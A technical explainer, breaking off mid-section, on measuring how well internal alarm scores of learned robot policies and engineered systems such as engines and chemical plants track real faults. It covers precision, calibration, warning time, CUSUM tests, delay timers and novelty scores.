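# How reliably the internal alarm signals of learned agents indicate real faults

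## What an internal alarm signal is and how its reliability is tested

A learned agent is a machine or program that learns its behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Robot arms, drones, autopilots and language models that carry out tasks on a computer can all be learned agents. Many have a monitor, a component that computes a number called the alarm score, which should rise as things go wrong. When the score passes a fixed limit, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or a backup system may step in. The signal is internal because it comes from the agent's own sensors, actions or inner computations, before any outside check of the result. Whether the alarm deserves attention depends on how closely the score follows real faults and failures. Engineers measure this in several ways, and a monitor can do well on one measure and badly on another.

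This section uses the example of a robot arm that moves mugs from a kitchen table to a shelf. A policy, the learned function that turns observations into actions, controls the arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the usual inputs of a modern robot policy as camera images, a written instruction, and measurements of the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The policy often outputs a short sequence of future actions, which the arm carries out before the policy runs again.

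Engineers train such policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy demonstrations, which people usually record by steering the robot. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts and receives a numerical reward for how well they went, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a large model trained on web images and text, which engineers then adapt to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction. They can train it on demonstrations first and with reinforcement learning later. Whatever the method, engineers add a monitor because the policy outputs an action at every step, even in situations it handles badly.

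### From observation to response

One attempt to move one mug is an episode, or rollout. It ends when the mug stands on the shelf or when a time limit of 30 seconds runs out, which at ten steps a second makes at most 300 steps. At every step $t$ the monitor takes in the latest observation, perhaps with the policy's planned action or its internal activations, and computes a score $s_t$. The alarm comes at the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold $\theta$:

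$$t_{\text{alarm}} = \min\{t : s_t > \theta\}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. At step 90 the gripper closes slightly off-centre on the mug, and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.35. At step 140 the mug begins to tilt and the score jumps to 0.7. The monitor raises an alarm, the arm stops, and somebody straightens the mug. Without this intervention, the mug would have hit the floor at step 180.

Any step in this chain can fail. The camera may not show the tilt, the score may not react to it, the threshold may be too high, or the response may make matters worse, as when the robot stops abruptly with a full mug of coffee already tilted. Control engineers distinguish the response from the earlier steps. In the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, "monitoring" means recognising and indicating anomalies, while "supervision" adds the action that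 keeps the system running. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for learned robots. Evidence that a score predicts failure does not establish that acting on it improves the outcome. Testing that takes a separate experiment that includes the responses.

### Faults, failures and unusual inputs

An alarm could indicate at least three things. A fault is a defect or disturbance in a sensor, an actuator, the environment or a learned component that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when the agent does not do what it was meant to do, which here is to put a mug safely on the shelf. An unusual input (out-of-distribution, or OOD) is an observation unlike the data on which the agent or its monitor was trained. The three often occur together, but with the arm each can also occur alone.

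Suppose the gripper motor has worn down and delivers four-fifths of its proper force. The mugs are light enough that the arm still lifts them all, and the camera images look the same as before. The system has a fault, but there is no failure and nothing unusual in the input. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference on the subject, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active only when something, perhaps a heavy mug, makes it produce an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. Even then, many errors never cause a failure.

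Now put the arm in perfect order, with an ordinary mug in ordinary light. The policy's aim varies a little from one attempt to the next, and once in a hundred attempts it sets the mug down too near the edge of the shelf. The mug falls, although no part has departed from its usual condition and no input was strange. (Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, so on their usage somebody could still name one here, if only "the policy is not accurate enough". IFAC's definition, a deviation from the acceptable or usual condition, fits a monitor's work better, since a monitor needs some departure to detect.)

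Finally, somebody lays an orange tablecloth that appears nowhere in the training data, and the arm moves the mug without trouble. The input is unusual, but nothing is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones.

So an alarm about the tablecloth is correct if the monitor is meant to find unusual images, but false if it is meant to predict dropped mugs. Any reliability figure depends on which target the testers used.

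Labelling failures takes judgment too. Avižienis and colleagues observe that behaviour can comply with the written specification and still be unacceptable to the system's users. If the arm delivers the mug but knocks over a glass on the way, a test that checks only the mug records a success, and an alarm during the collision is counted as false. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, lists unsafe behaviour in nominally successful runs among the field's characteristic problems.

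### Counting right and wrong alarms

Robot researchers usually score alarms by episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failed episode with a warning at any step as a true positive, and a successful episode with no warning as a true negative. The false alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failed episodes in which it doesn't. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

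A false alarm rate can be much lower when counted per step than when counted per episode. If a successful episode lasts 200 steps and each step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the episode is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, assuming the steps are independent. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, though still far above 0.1%.

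When the alarm goes off, a person standing beside the arm wants to know whether it has really failed. The relevant measure is precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real failure. Precision depends on both the monitor and how often the arm fails. For example, if a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes, then over 1,000 episodes a larger share of its alarms will be real on an arm that fails often than on one that rarely fails.

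| In 1,000 episodes | Arm fails 1% of the time | Arm fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 200 |
| True alarms | 9 | 180 |
| False alarms | about 50 | 40 |
| Precision | 15% | 82% |
| Share of episodes without an alarm that fail anyway | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The monitor is identical in both columns. Its error rates imply that an alarm is 18 times as likely in a failing episode as in a good one (90% divided by 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is 15%. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, which is 82%. In general, with $p$ for the share of episodes that fail, $c$ for the share of failures caught and $f$ for the false alarm rate,

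$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Improving the arm lowers the share of its alarms that are correct, even if the monitor stays the same. If engineers retrain the policy and failures drop from 20% to 1%, an alarm that was usually right becomes wrong about 85 times in 100. In the laboratory, researchers need plenty of failures to test on, so they often choose hard tasks or disturb the robot on purpose. The precision they measure there will be much higher than in a kitchen where the arm nearly always succeeds.

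A monitor can be useful even if its precision is low. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold for acting should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does; treating patients at a 10% chance of disease, for example, means accepting up to nine needless treatments for each needed one. In the left-hand column, the staff accept about five and a half needless stops for each needed one. If a stop takes ten seconds and sweeping up a broken mug takes five minutes, the stops save time overall, provided that each needed stop prevents a breakage.

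### Five tests of an alarm score

False alarms, misses and precision describe a score only after someone has set a threshold. The score itself carries more information, and people interpret it directly. For example, they may assume that 0.9 is worse than 0.7 or that 0.3 means a 30% risk, and each of these assumptions needs its own test.

The usual measure of how well an alarm score ranks failures above successes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose each episode is represented by its highest score, and two failed episodes peak at 0.9 and 0.5 while three successful ones peak at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. AUROC stands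 for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold.

Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC is misleading when failures are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that it can be, because even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when successes are plentiful. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures ranking and was never meant to reflect costs, though they agree that it is incomplete. The two columns of the table suggest that both sides are partly right. The monitor could have the same AUROC on both arms, and that would correctly describe how well it ranks. But anyone who took a high AUROC to mean that the next alarm is probably real would be badly wrong on the arm that rarely fails.

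A score is well calibrated if it matches the observed failure rate, so that the arm fails in about 30 of every 100 episodes that score 0.3, and likewise at other values. A monitor can rank episodes well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but gives near-certain failures a risk below 1%. Conversely, a monitor that outputs 0.01 in every episode of an arm that fails 1% of the time matches the overall failure rate but cannot tell a good episode from a bad one.

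Many alarm scores start out as something other than a probability, such as a distance from the training data or a residual, which is the difference between a model's prediction and a sensor's measurement. Engineers can use past episodes to fit a conversion from the score to a probability. They can also leave the score alone and calibrate only the threshold. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past cases to set a threshold with a chosen error rate, which holds if new cases resemble the old ones.

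An alarm score can be a well-calibrated probability of failure without indicating how severe the failure would be. Suppose a robot arm has a 95% chance of setting a mug down two centimetres out of place in one situation, and a 40% chance of hitting someone's hand in another. A calibrated score is higher for the misplaced mug. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences, from minor ones, whose harm is comparable to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater. To test whether a score tracks severity, someone has to grade the failures, for instance by the damage done or the force of a collision, and check whether worse failures get higher scores. A data set that records only success or failure can't be used for this test, however large it is.

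**Does the alarm come early enough?** Warning time is the time between the alarm and the failure. In the example, the alarm came at step 140 and the fall would have come at step 180, four seconds later. That is ample for an automatic stop but rather tight for a person at the other end of the kitchen. Computation also reduces the warning time, so if the monitor needs two seconds to process an image, the person gets only the remaining two.

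Counting an alarm at any step ignores when the alarm came. Suppose the mug hits the floor at step 180, the arm keeps grasping at air until the time limit, and the alarm comes at step 250. The monitor would still be credited with catching the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore counts early detection separately, which requires an alarm no later than the moment of failure. Someone has to mark that moment in each failed episode, and it may come long after things began to go wrong. Kim and colleagues stress that in long tasks an early mistake can have no visible effect until a later contact with an object, as happened with the off-centre grip here.

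There is also a trap in the test itself, which Li and colleagues analyse. Successful episodes stop as soon as the mug is on the shelf, while failed ones tend to run to the time limit. Replace the monitor with a clock that raises an alarm after step $\tau$ and takes in nothing about the arm or the mug. It catches every failed episode that lasts longer than $\tau$ and stays quiet in every successful episode that has ended by then. Write $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ for the shares of successful and failed episodes that have ended by step $\tau$. The clock's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left undisturbed, is

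$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - F_F(\tau)) + F_S(\tau)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\big]$$

If 90% of successes are over by step 200 and every failure runs to step 300, an alarm that goes off at step 200 in any episode still running scores 95%, even though it uses only elapsed time. Li and colleagues correct for this by picking a fixed step and comparing only the episodes still running then, using only the alarms raised up to that point. The time-based alarm then treats every episode alike and scores 50%, so anything a monitor scores above that comes from something other than elapsed time.

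Engineers fit a monitor and its threshold under one set of conditions and use them under another. This difference, called distribution shift, can affect some properties of the score and leave others intact. Suppose a new kitchen lamp adds 0.2 to every score. The ranking within the newly lit kitchen stays the same, so AUROC there does not change, but successful episodes that used to peak at 0.45 now peak at 0.65 and set off the alarm. A new threshold would fix this. But if the household buys glass mugs that the camera barely detects, the score may not react to a slipping mug at all, and then no threshold will help.

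A change in the failure rate alone is enough to upset calibration. Suppose a score is well calibrated on the arm that fails 20% of the time and is then used on the arm that fails 1% of the time, with the scores of good and bad episodes otherwise distributed as before. By the odds calculation used in the table, a reading of 0.3 now corresponds to a failure chance of about 1.7%. The score still ranks episodes as well as it did, but this reading overstates the chance of failure by a factor of nearly 18. To find out which properties survive a move, testers have to keep the monitor and its threshold unchanged, record new episodes in the new conditions, and measure ranking, calibration, severity and warning time again.

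## Fault detection and alarm design in engineered systems

Engineers of chemical plants, engines and aircraft faced much the same problem long before robots learned from demonstrations. They needed a number that rises when something breaks and an alarm that operators have reason to believe. They usually understand their machines better than anyone understands a learned policy, because they can use physics to predict roughly what each sensor should read. Their alarms are still often wrong, for reasons that also apply to learned agents.

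### From prediction to alarm

Take an engine with a sensor for the air pressure in its intake. A model of the engine takes in the speed, the throttle angle and the airflow, and predicts the pressure. Suppose it predicts 1.50 bar and the sensor reads 1.20 bar. The difference of −0.30 bar is the residual:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the measurement at step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction. One odd reading may be electrical noise, so the monitor usually filters the residual, for instance by averaging the last few values. It then compares the size of the result with a threshold. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) gives the most common test for several residuals at once, which is to square each residual, add the squares, and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds the threshold. Squaring makes a reading that is too low count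 as much as one that is too high.

In the ideal case, which *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes, the residual is zero without a fault and non-zero with one. The threshold could then be zero. Real residuals have three parts:

$$r_t = \text{effect of the fault} + \text{model error} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose noise moves the pressure reading by up to 0.02 bar, and the model is wrong by up to 0.05 bar when the driver accelerates hard. A healthy engine then produces residuals of up to 0.07 bar, so a threshold of zero would keep the alarm on nearly all the time. A threshold of 0.07 bar prevents these false alarms, but the monitor will then usually miss a sensor that reads 0.03 bar too low. Model error can also hide a fault. If the prediction and the sensor reading are both 0.05 bar too low, the residual is zero.

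Filtering a signal by averaging $m$ independent values divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, but it slows the response and does not remove the error from a model that is wrong in the same direction at every step. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, gives a simulated example with one sample a second. An eight-sample average cut the samples wrongly above the threshold from 39 to none and those wrongly below it from 263 to 31, but delayed the alarm by six seconds.

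Model error is harder to deal with, especially when engineers learn the model from data. Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, trained neural networks on fault-free recordings from an engine test bench. Eight separately trained copies of one network agreed fairly well in steady running and less well when the engine's operation changed quickly. Jung warns that a large residual can mean either a fault or an operating condition missing from the training data. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses one remedy, which is to divide each residual by the spread the model predicts at that moment, so that the same residual counts for less when the predicted spread is wide. This only works if the predicted spread is wide where the model is inaccurate.

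A low average false alarm rate can hide a monitor that fails badly in a few conditions. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, tested a monitor for five engine sensors at speeds they had left out of its training. Each test case was a group of 20 measured operating points. The monitor raised alarms on 80.0% of the groups with an artificial fault and on 6.8% of the healthy ones. They repeated the test with 21 combinations of left-out speeds and random seeds, and all 169 false alarms came from two of these. If every combination had the same number of healthy groups, the false alarm rate in those two was about 70%. An operator who ran the engine mostly at speeds where the monitor fails this way would find it useless.

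A model can also go out of date. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) compares a fixed temperature limit of 130 °C with tests on residuals, for ship motors with simulated faults. Each method was allowed about one false alarm in 11 years of operation. The residual tests that corrected for slow drift typically detected a fault 26 to 42 minutes before the fixed limit did. But when the data drifted upwards and the residual test made no correction, its precision fell to 0.818, compared with roughly 0.99 or better for the other methods. The fixed limit had almost perfect precision, so its main disadvantage was later detection.

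### Finding the faulty part

One residual can reveal that something is wrong. To find out what, engineers build several, each from a different part of the model, so that each responds to some faults and ignores others. They record these responses in a fault signature matrix. Here is an invented one for the engine:

| | Pressure sensor fault | Airflow sensor fault | Air leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual A | responds | | responds |
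| Residual B | | responds | responds |
| Residual C | responds | responds | |

If A and C are large and B is near zero, the pressure sensor is probably faulty. Jung defines one fault as isolable from another if at least one residual responds to the first but not the second, so every fault in this matrix is isolable from the other two. In practice, though, each residual has its own threshold. A small pressure sensor fault may push A over its threshold but leave C just under, and then the engineer can't tell a bad sensor from a leak.

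Faults in real engines are also harder to tell apart than the matrix suggests, because the engine's parts affect one another. On Jung's test bench, the residuals for a leak in the intake manifold overlapped with those for a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor. Jung finds this reasonable, since both faults are in the same part of the engine.

A bad reading can also spoil the predictions for good sensors. If the model uses the airflow reading to predict the pressure, a faulty airflow sensor makes the pressure prediction wrong, and the largest residual may then belong to the healthy pressure sensor. Dahiya and Gupta tried to solve this by replacing each suspect reading with an estimate and checking whether the prediction for another sensor improved. Among the groups that raised alarms, the procedure picked the right sensor 96.7% of the time. But picking the sensor with the largest adjusted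 error worked about as well, with 91.8% of the resulting diagnoses correct, compared with 92.1% for the procedure. The problem therefore seems to have mattered little on this engine.

Unfamiliar faults were a bigger problem. The system could identify five types of fault. When Dahiya and Gupta tested it on faults outside that list, such as a stuck reading or two bad sensors at once, it still reported one of its five types for 90.2% to 98.5% of the groups, even though it could withhold a diagnosis. So an alarm may correctly indicate a fault but name the wrong type.

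A short list of likely faults is more dependable than a single diagnosis. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a framework for running chemical plants with AI agents, tested a rule-based diagnosis method in 20 fault scenarios. The method ranked a true fault first in 14 of them and among the top three in all 20. Most of the mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a blocked vent and a biased pressure sensor, which both begin with an abnormal pressure reading.

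### Faults that feedback hides

A monitor detects a fault through the changes it causes in the measurements. But most machines have a controller that acts to keep the measurements near their target values, so it also counteracts these changes. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect.

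The worn gripper motor from the previous section delivers four-fifths of its proper force. Suppose the controller has to hold a mug with 10 newtons, and a healthy motor delivers exactly the force commanded. With the worn motor, the first command of 10 newtons produces only 8, so the controller raises the command until the force sensor reads 10, which happens at a command of 12.5. A monitor that only compares the measured force with its target now finds no difference. A monitor that also uses the command predicts 12.5 newtons, measures 10, and gets a residual of −2.5.

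The controller can compensate only until it reaches its maximum command. If that maximum is 15 newtons, the worn gripper can deliver at most 12. A heavy mug that needs 14 will slip, even though the force readings looked normal with all the lighter mugs.

Researchers often study fault detection on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a standard set of faults and disturbances. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) describes one disturbance that begins at the 161st sample. After the 350th sample, about nine and a half hours later, the plant's control performance has fully recovered, although the disturbance is still present. A monitor that tracks only the controlled measurements might show an alarm for those hours and then clear it, as if the fault had been fixed.

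Evidence of a fault remains in the controllers' commands, but a changed command doesn't prove that there is a fault. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) illustrates this with two cases from the same plant. When the plant loses one of its feeds, the controllers can hold some measurements near their targets only through large changes in how the plant's inputs and outputs are related. When the cooling water arrives at a different temperature, the controller moves a valve, and the plant otherwise behaves as before. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unusual valve position would report a fault in the second case, even though the control system is working as intended.

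A better test is whether a command still has its usual effect. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) estimates changes in those effects. In one of its tests, the plant loses feed pressure and the controller compensates by adjusting a valve. The method identified the affected valve in 248 of 249 cases (83 recordings, each evaluated with three versions of the model, so the cases are not independent). A linear time-series model identified it in all 249. Both results come from the end of each recording, and each estimate uses 19.2 hours of data. The results show that the fault remains detectable after the controller compensates, but not that either method can alert an operator within minutes.

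Automatic control can also hide a problem from people. A safety alert by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Flying in Icing Conditions?*, warns pilots about leaving the autopilot on as ice builds up. Ice changes the forces needed to hold the aircraft steady, which a pilot flying by hand can feel. The autopilot supplies those forces itself, so the pilot may not notice the ice. The NTSB notes that some aircraft manuals call for disconnecting the autopilot from time to time to feel how the aircraft handles.

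A robot policy that takes a new camera image before each set of actions is also a feedback controller. It may repeatedly correct a drifting arm and still finish the task, in which case only the amount of correction reveals the fault.

### Adding up small deviations

Large, sudden faults are easier to detect than gradual ones. In *OperAItor*'s tests, the monitor confirmed a pump failure, a loss of cooling and a biased sensor within one to two minutes. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a valve was gradually losing capacity, because the pressure first had to move far enough from normal to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would have detected the valve fault sooner but caused more false alarms.

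The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, gets round part of this problem by adding up small deviations over time:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - v - k), \qquad g_0 = 0$$

Here $e_t$ is the reading at step $t$, which can be a residual, its size or any other alarm score. The constant $v$ is the average reading in normal operation, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the detection of a later fault. To detect a fall in the readings, engineers run a second sum with the signs reversed.

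*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies the test to the inputs of learned systems, gives half the standard deviation of normal readings as a common setting for $k$ and four times that standard deviation for $h$. Suppose normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that $v = 0$, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$. If a fault raises the average reading to 1 and keeps it there, each step adds about $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to the total, which passes 4 after about eight steps.

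A fair comparison with an alarm on single readings requires both to give false alarms equally often. When readings are independent and normally distributed, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 336 samples. A single-reading alarm with a threshold of 2.75 has the same false alarm rate, but takes 25 samples on average to detect the same fault, about three times as long as the CUSUM.

The single-reading alarm is better at catching a brief fault. If the reading jumps to 4 for one step and returns to 0, the single-reading alarm catches it immediately. The CUSUM total, starting from zero, rises only to 3.5, below the alarm threshold of 4, and then falls by 0.5 a step back to zero. A robot that knocks into a glass once may produce a reading like this.

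The choice of $k$ determines which faults are too small to make the total grow. If a fault raises the average reading by only 0.3, the total loses 0.2 a step on average, however long the fault lasts. Setting $k$ too low is a worse error. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains that the total then keeps growing in normal operation and eventually reaches any threshold. This mistake is easy to make when $e_t$ is the size of a residual, because sizes are never negative and their normal average is above zero. A change after installation can also make $k$ too low. The new kitchen lamp in the previous section added 0.2 to every score, so if $k$ is less than 0.2 and $v$ still has its old value, the lamp alone will eventually set off the alarm.

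When Jung compared individual samples from a real engine, one residual barely distinguished a fault in the intake pressure sensor from normal running. The CUSUM total for the same residual made the fault easier to detect because it stayed small in normal running and rose while the fault was present.

### What counts as an alarm

Plant engineers don't count every score over a threshold as an alarm. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the definition from ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), that an alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The worn gripper motor might not meet this definition. If the repair can wait until next month's service, a note in the maintenance log is enough, even though the fault is real and the monitor detected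 it correctly.

Many industrial alarms fail this condition. Wang and Chen (2014), in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, examined a power plant in China where one temperature alarm on a generator came on 1,117 times in 24 hours. Every one of those alarms cleared in under six seconds, too soon for anyone to do anything about it. Engineers call this chattering. A reading that hovers near the threshold crosses it over and over, and each crossing counts as a new alarm. (What a flood of alarms does to the people who receive them is a matter for a later section.)

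A deadband reduces chattering by using separate limits for raising and clearing the alarm. An alarm might come on at 80 °C and clear only below 75 °C, so that a temperature fluctuating between 79 and 81 causes one alarm instead of dozens. A delay timer instead makes the alarm wait before changing state. With an on-delay of $n$ samples, the alarm comes on only after $n$ consecutive samples above the threshold, and with an off-delay of $m$ samples, it clears only after $m$ consecutive samples below it. Wang and Chen point out that a six-second timer would have been enough for the generator alarm.

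Either device can leave the alarm on after the condition has passed, and an on-delay can leave it off while the condition holds. ISA acknowledges this in a note to its definition of an active alarm. The alarm record and the score record are therefore different data for someone testing a monitor. A monitor with a good score may have a poor alarm record because its timer was badly chosen.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012) use three measures to judge alarm designs in *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems*. In this literature, the false alarm rate is usually the share of fault-free samples during which the alarm is on. The missed alarm rate is the share of faulty samples during which it is off. The average alarm delay is the average time from the start of a fault to the alarm. Both rates count samples rather than fault episodes, so a monitor that detects every fault ten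 samples late has a missed alarm rate above zero even though it misses no faults.

### Waiting for three samples in a row

Suppose fault-free readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, faulty readings follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, and an alarm sounds whenever a single reading exceeds 2. A fault-free reading exceeds 2 with probability 0.0228, and a faulty one with probability 0.841. The alarm therefore sounds falsely about once every 44 fault-free readings ($1/0.0228$) and detects a fault after 1.2 readings on average ($1/0.841$), counting the first faulty reading.

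Now require three samples in a row. Write $p$ for the chance that one sample exceeds the threshold, and $T_n$ for the average wait until $n$ in a row have done so. To get $n$ in a row, the monitor first needs $n-1$ in a row and then one more sample. If that sample falls below the threshold, which happens with probability $1-p$, the count starts again from nothing:

$$T_n = T_{n-1} + 1 + (1-p)\,T_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T_n = \frac{T_{n-1} + 1}{p}$$

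With $T_0 = 0$, this gives the same result as Wang and Chen's formula for the average delay, $(1-p^n)/\big((1-p)\,p^n\big)$. As $n$ rises from 1 to 2 to 3, the average wait for an alarm grows from 1.2 to 2.6 to 4.3 samples when readings are faulty, and from 44 to about 2,000 to about 87,000 when they are normal. At one sample a second, raising $n$ from 1 to 3 reduces false alarms from one every 44 seconds to about one a day, and delays the alarm for a real fault by about three seconds.

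Raising the threshold could remove as many false alarms, but it would delay detection more. A single-sample alarm would need a threshold of about 4.2 to give only one false alarm in 87,000 samples. It would then take about nine samples to detect the fault, twice as long as with the timer.

What the timer gives up is short faults:

| | One sample | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a false alarm | 44 samples | about 87,000 samples |
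| Average wait to detect a lasting fault | 1.2 samples | 4.3 samples |
| Chance of missing a fault that lasts 3 samples | 0.4% | 40% |
| Chance of missing a fault that lasts 10 samples | almost 0 | 2% |

The rule for clearing the alarm also affects the missed alarm rate, which is the share of faulty samples during which the alarm is off. Without any timer, this rate is 15.9%, because the reading dips below 2 that often. With a three-sample off-delay added to the on-delay, Wang and Chen's formulas give a rate of 1.4%, since short dips no longer clear the alarm. A deadband also reduces missed alarms. If the alarm comes on above 2 and clears below 1, with no timer, the missed alarm rate drops to 2.6%, but the false alarm rate rises from 2.3% to 2.6% because each false alarm lasts a little longer.

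The example flatters timers in one respect, which is that its fault is large. Adnan works through a weaker one, with faulty readings centred on 2 and more widely spread, and with on- and off-delays of equal length. The threshold is set where the false and missed alarm rates are equal:

| Samples in a row | False and missed alarm rates | Average delay in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 0.2 |
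| 2 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 |

Adnan counts an alarm on the first faulty sample as a delay of zero, so these delays are one sample shorter than they would be in the example above. If the plant can accept at most 4% false alarms, 3% missed alarms and a delay of six samples, only the four-sample timer meets these limits. If the delay must instead stay under three samples, no timer in the table meets all the limits, and the engineers need either a better signal or looser limits.

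All these figures assume that the samples are independent, meaning that one high reading does not make another more likely. This assumption often fails in plants. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017), in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes*, note that feedback control creates strong correlations even where the plant would have none without it. Designers then have to estimate the joint probability of several high readings in a row, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

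For a rough calculation, suppose normal readings still exceed the threshold once in 44 samples, but each reading above it has a 60% chance of being followed by another. A new run of high readings then begins about once in 110 samples, and one that reaches three samples begins about once in 305. Requiring three high readings in a row therefore reduces false alarms by a factor of a little less than three, compared with nearly 2,000 when samples are independent.

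The scores of learned monitors are likely to be closer to the correlated case. A robot's camera images a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever causes an error on one image will probably cause the same error on the next two. A delay timer therefore helps these monitors less than it does in the standard example. Engineers can space the samples further apart to make them more nearly independent, but collecting three samples then takes longer, and the robot may drop a mug before the alarm sounds.

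## Alarm scores from a learned model of normal operation

An engineer can write an equation for the pressure in an engine's intake, but not for what a camera above a kitchen table should show next. Engineers can instead fit a model to recordings of a robot working normally, which are easy to get, and use the mismatch between the model and the latest data as the alarm score. They don't need to collect examples of faults. But the score rises only when a fault disturbs something the model has learned to expect, so this method misses some faults.

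### Scores for a single moment

Let $x$ be a list of numbers that describes one moment, such as the arm's joint angles and motor currents. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $x$ lies from the average $\mu$ of the normal recordings. It also uses their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds how much each number varies and which numbers vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

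Suppose a joint's motor current and speed each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A current of 1 scores about 1 when the speed is also 1, but 20 when the speed is −1, although each reading is just as close to its average in both cases. The formula assumes that normal data form a single cloud around the average. If the arm spends its time either at the table or at the shelf, its average position is somewhere between them, and that position scores 0 even though the arm is rarely there.

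A kernel density estimate avoids this assumption. It places a small bump $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ recorded points and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad z = -\log \hat p(x)$$

The score is high where few recorded points are nearby, whatever the shape of the data. It becomes less reliable as the number of variables $d$ grows. Dividing the range of each of six joint angles into ten intervals gives a million combinations, but an hour of recording at ten steps a second gives only 36,000 points. Most harmless positions therefore have no close neighbour in the recordings and score high. Widening the bump around each recorded point lowers their scores, but it also lowers the scores of positions that should score high.

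An autoencoder can take much larger inputs, such as images. It is a neural network in two parts. An encoder $f$ compresses the input to a few numbers, and a decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the input from them. The score is the reconstruction error:

$$z = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

Engineers train the network only on normal data and expect it to reconstruct anything else poorly. However, it often reconstructs abnormal data well too, as explained later in this section.

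### Scores for a transition

A dynamics model predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Researchers often call it a world model, especially when it works from images. The model's prediction error is a residual, like the ones engineers compute for engines.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use a cautious version. They train $M$ networks, draw $K$ predictions $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ from each, and keep only the smallest error:

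$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \rVert^2$$

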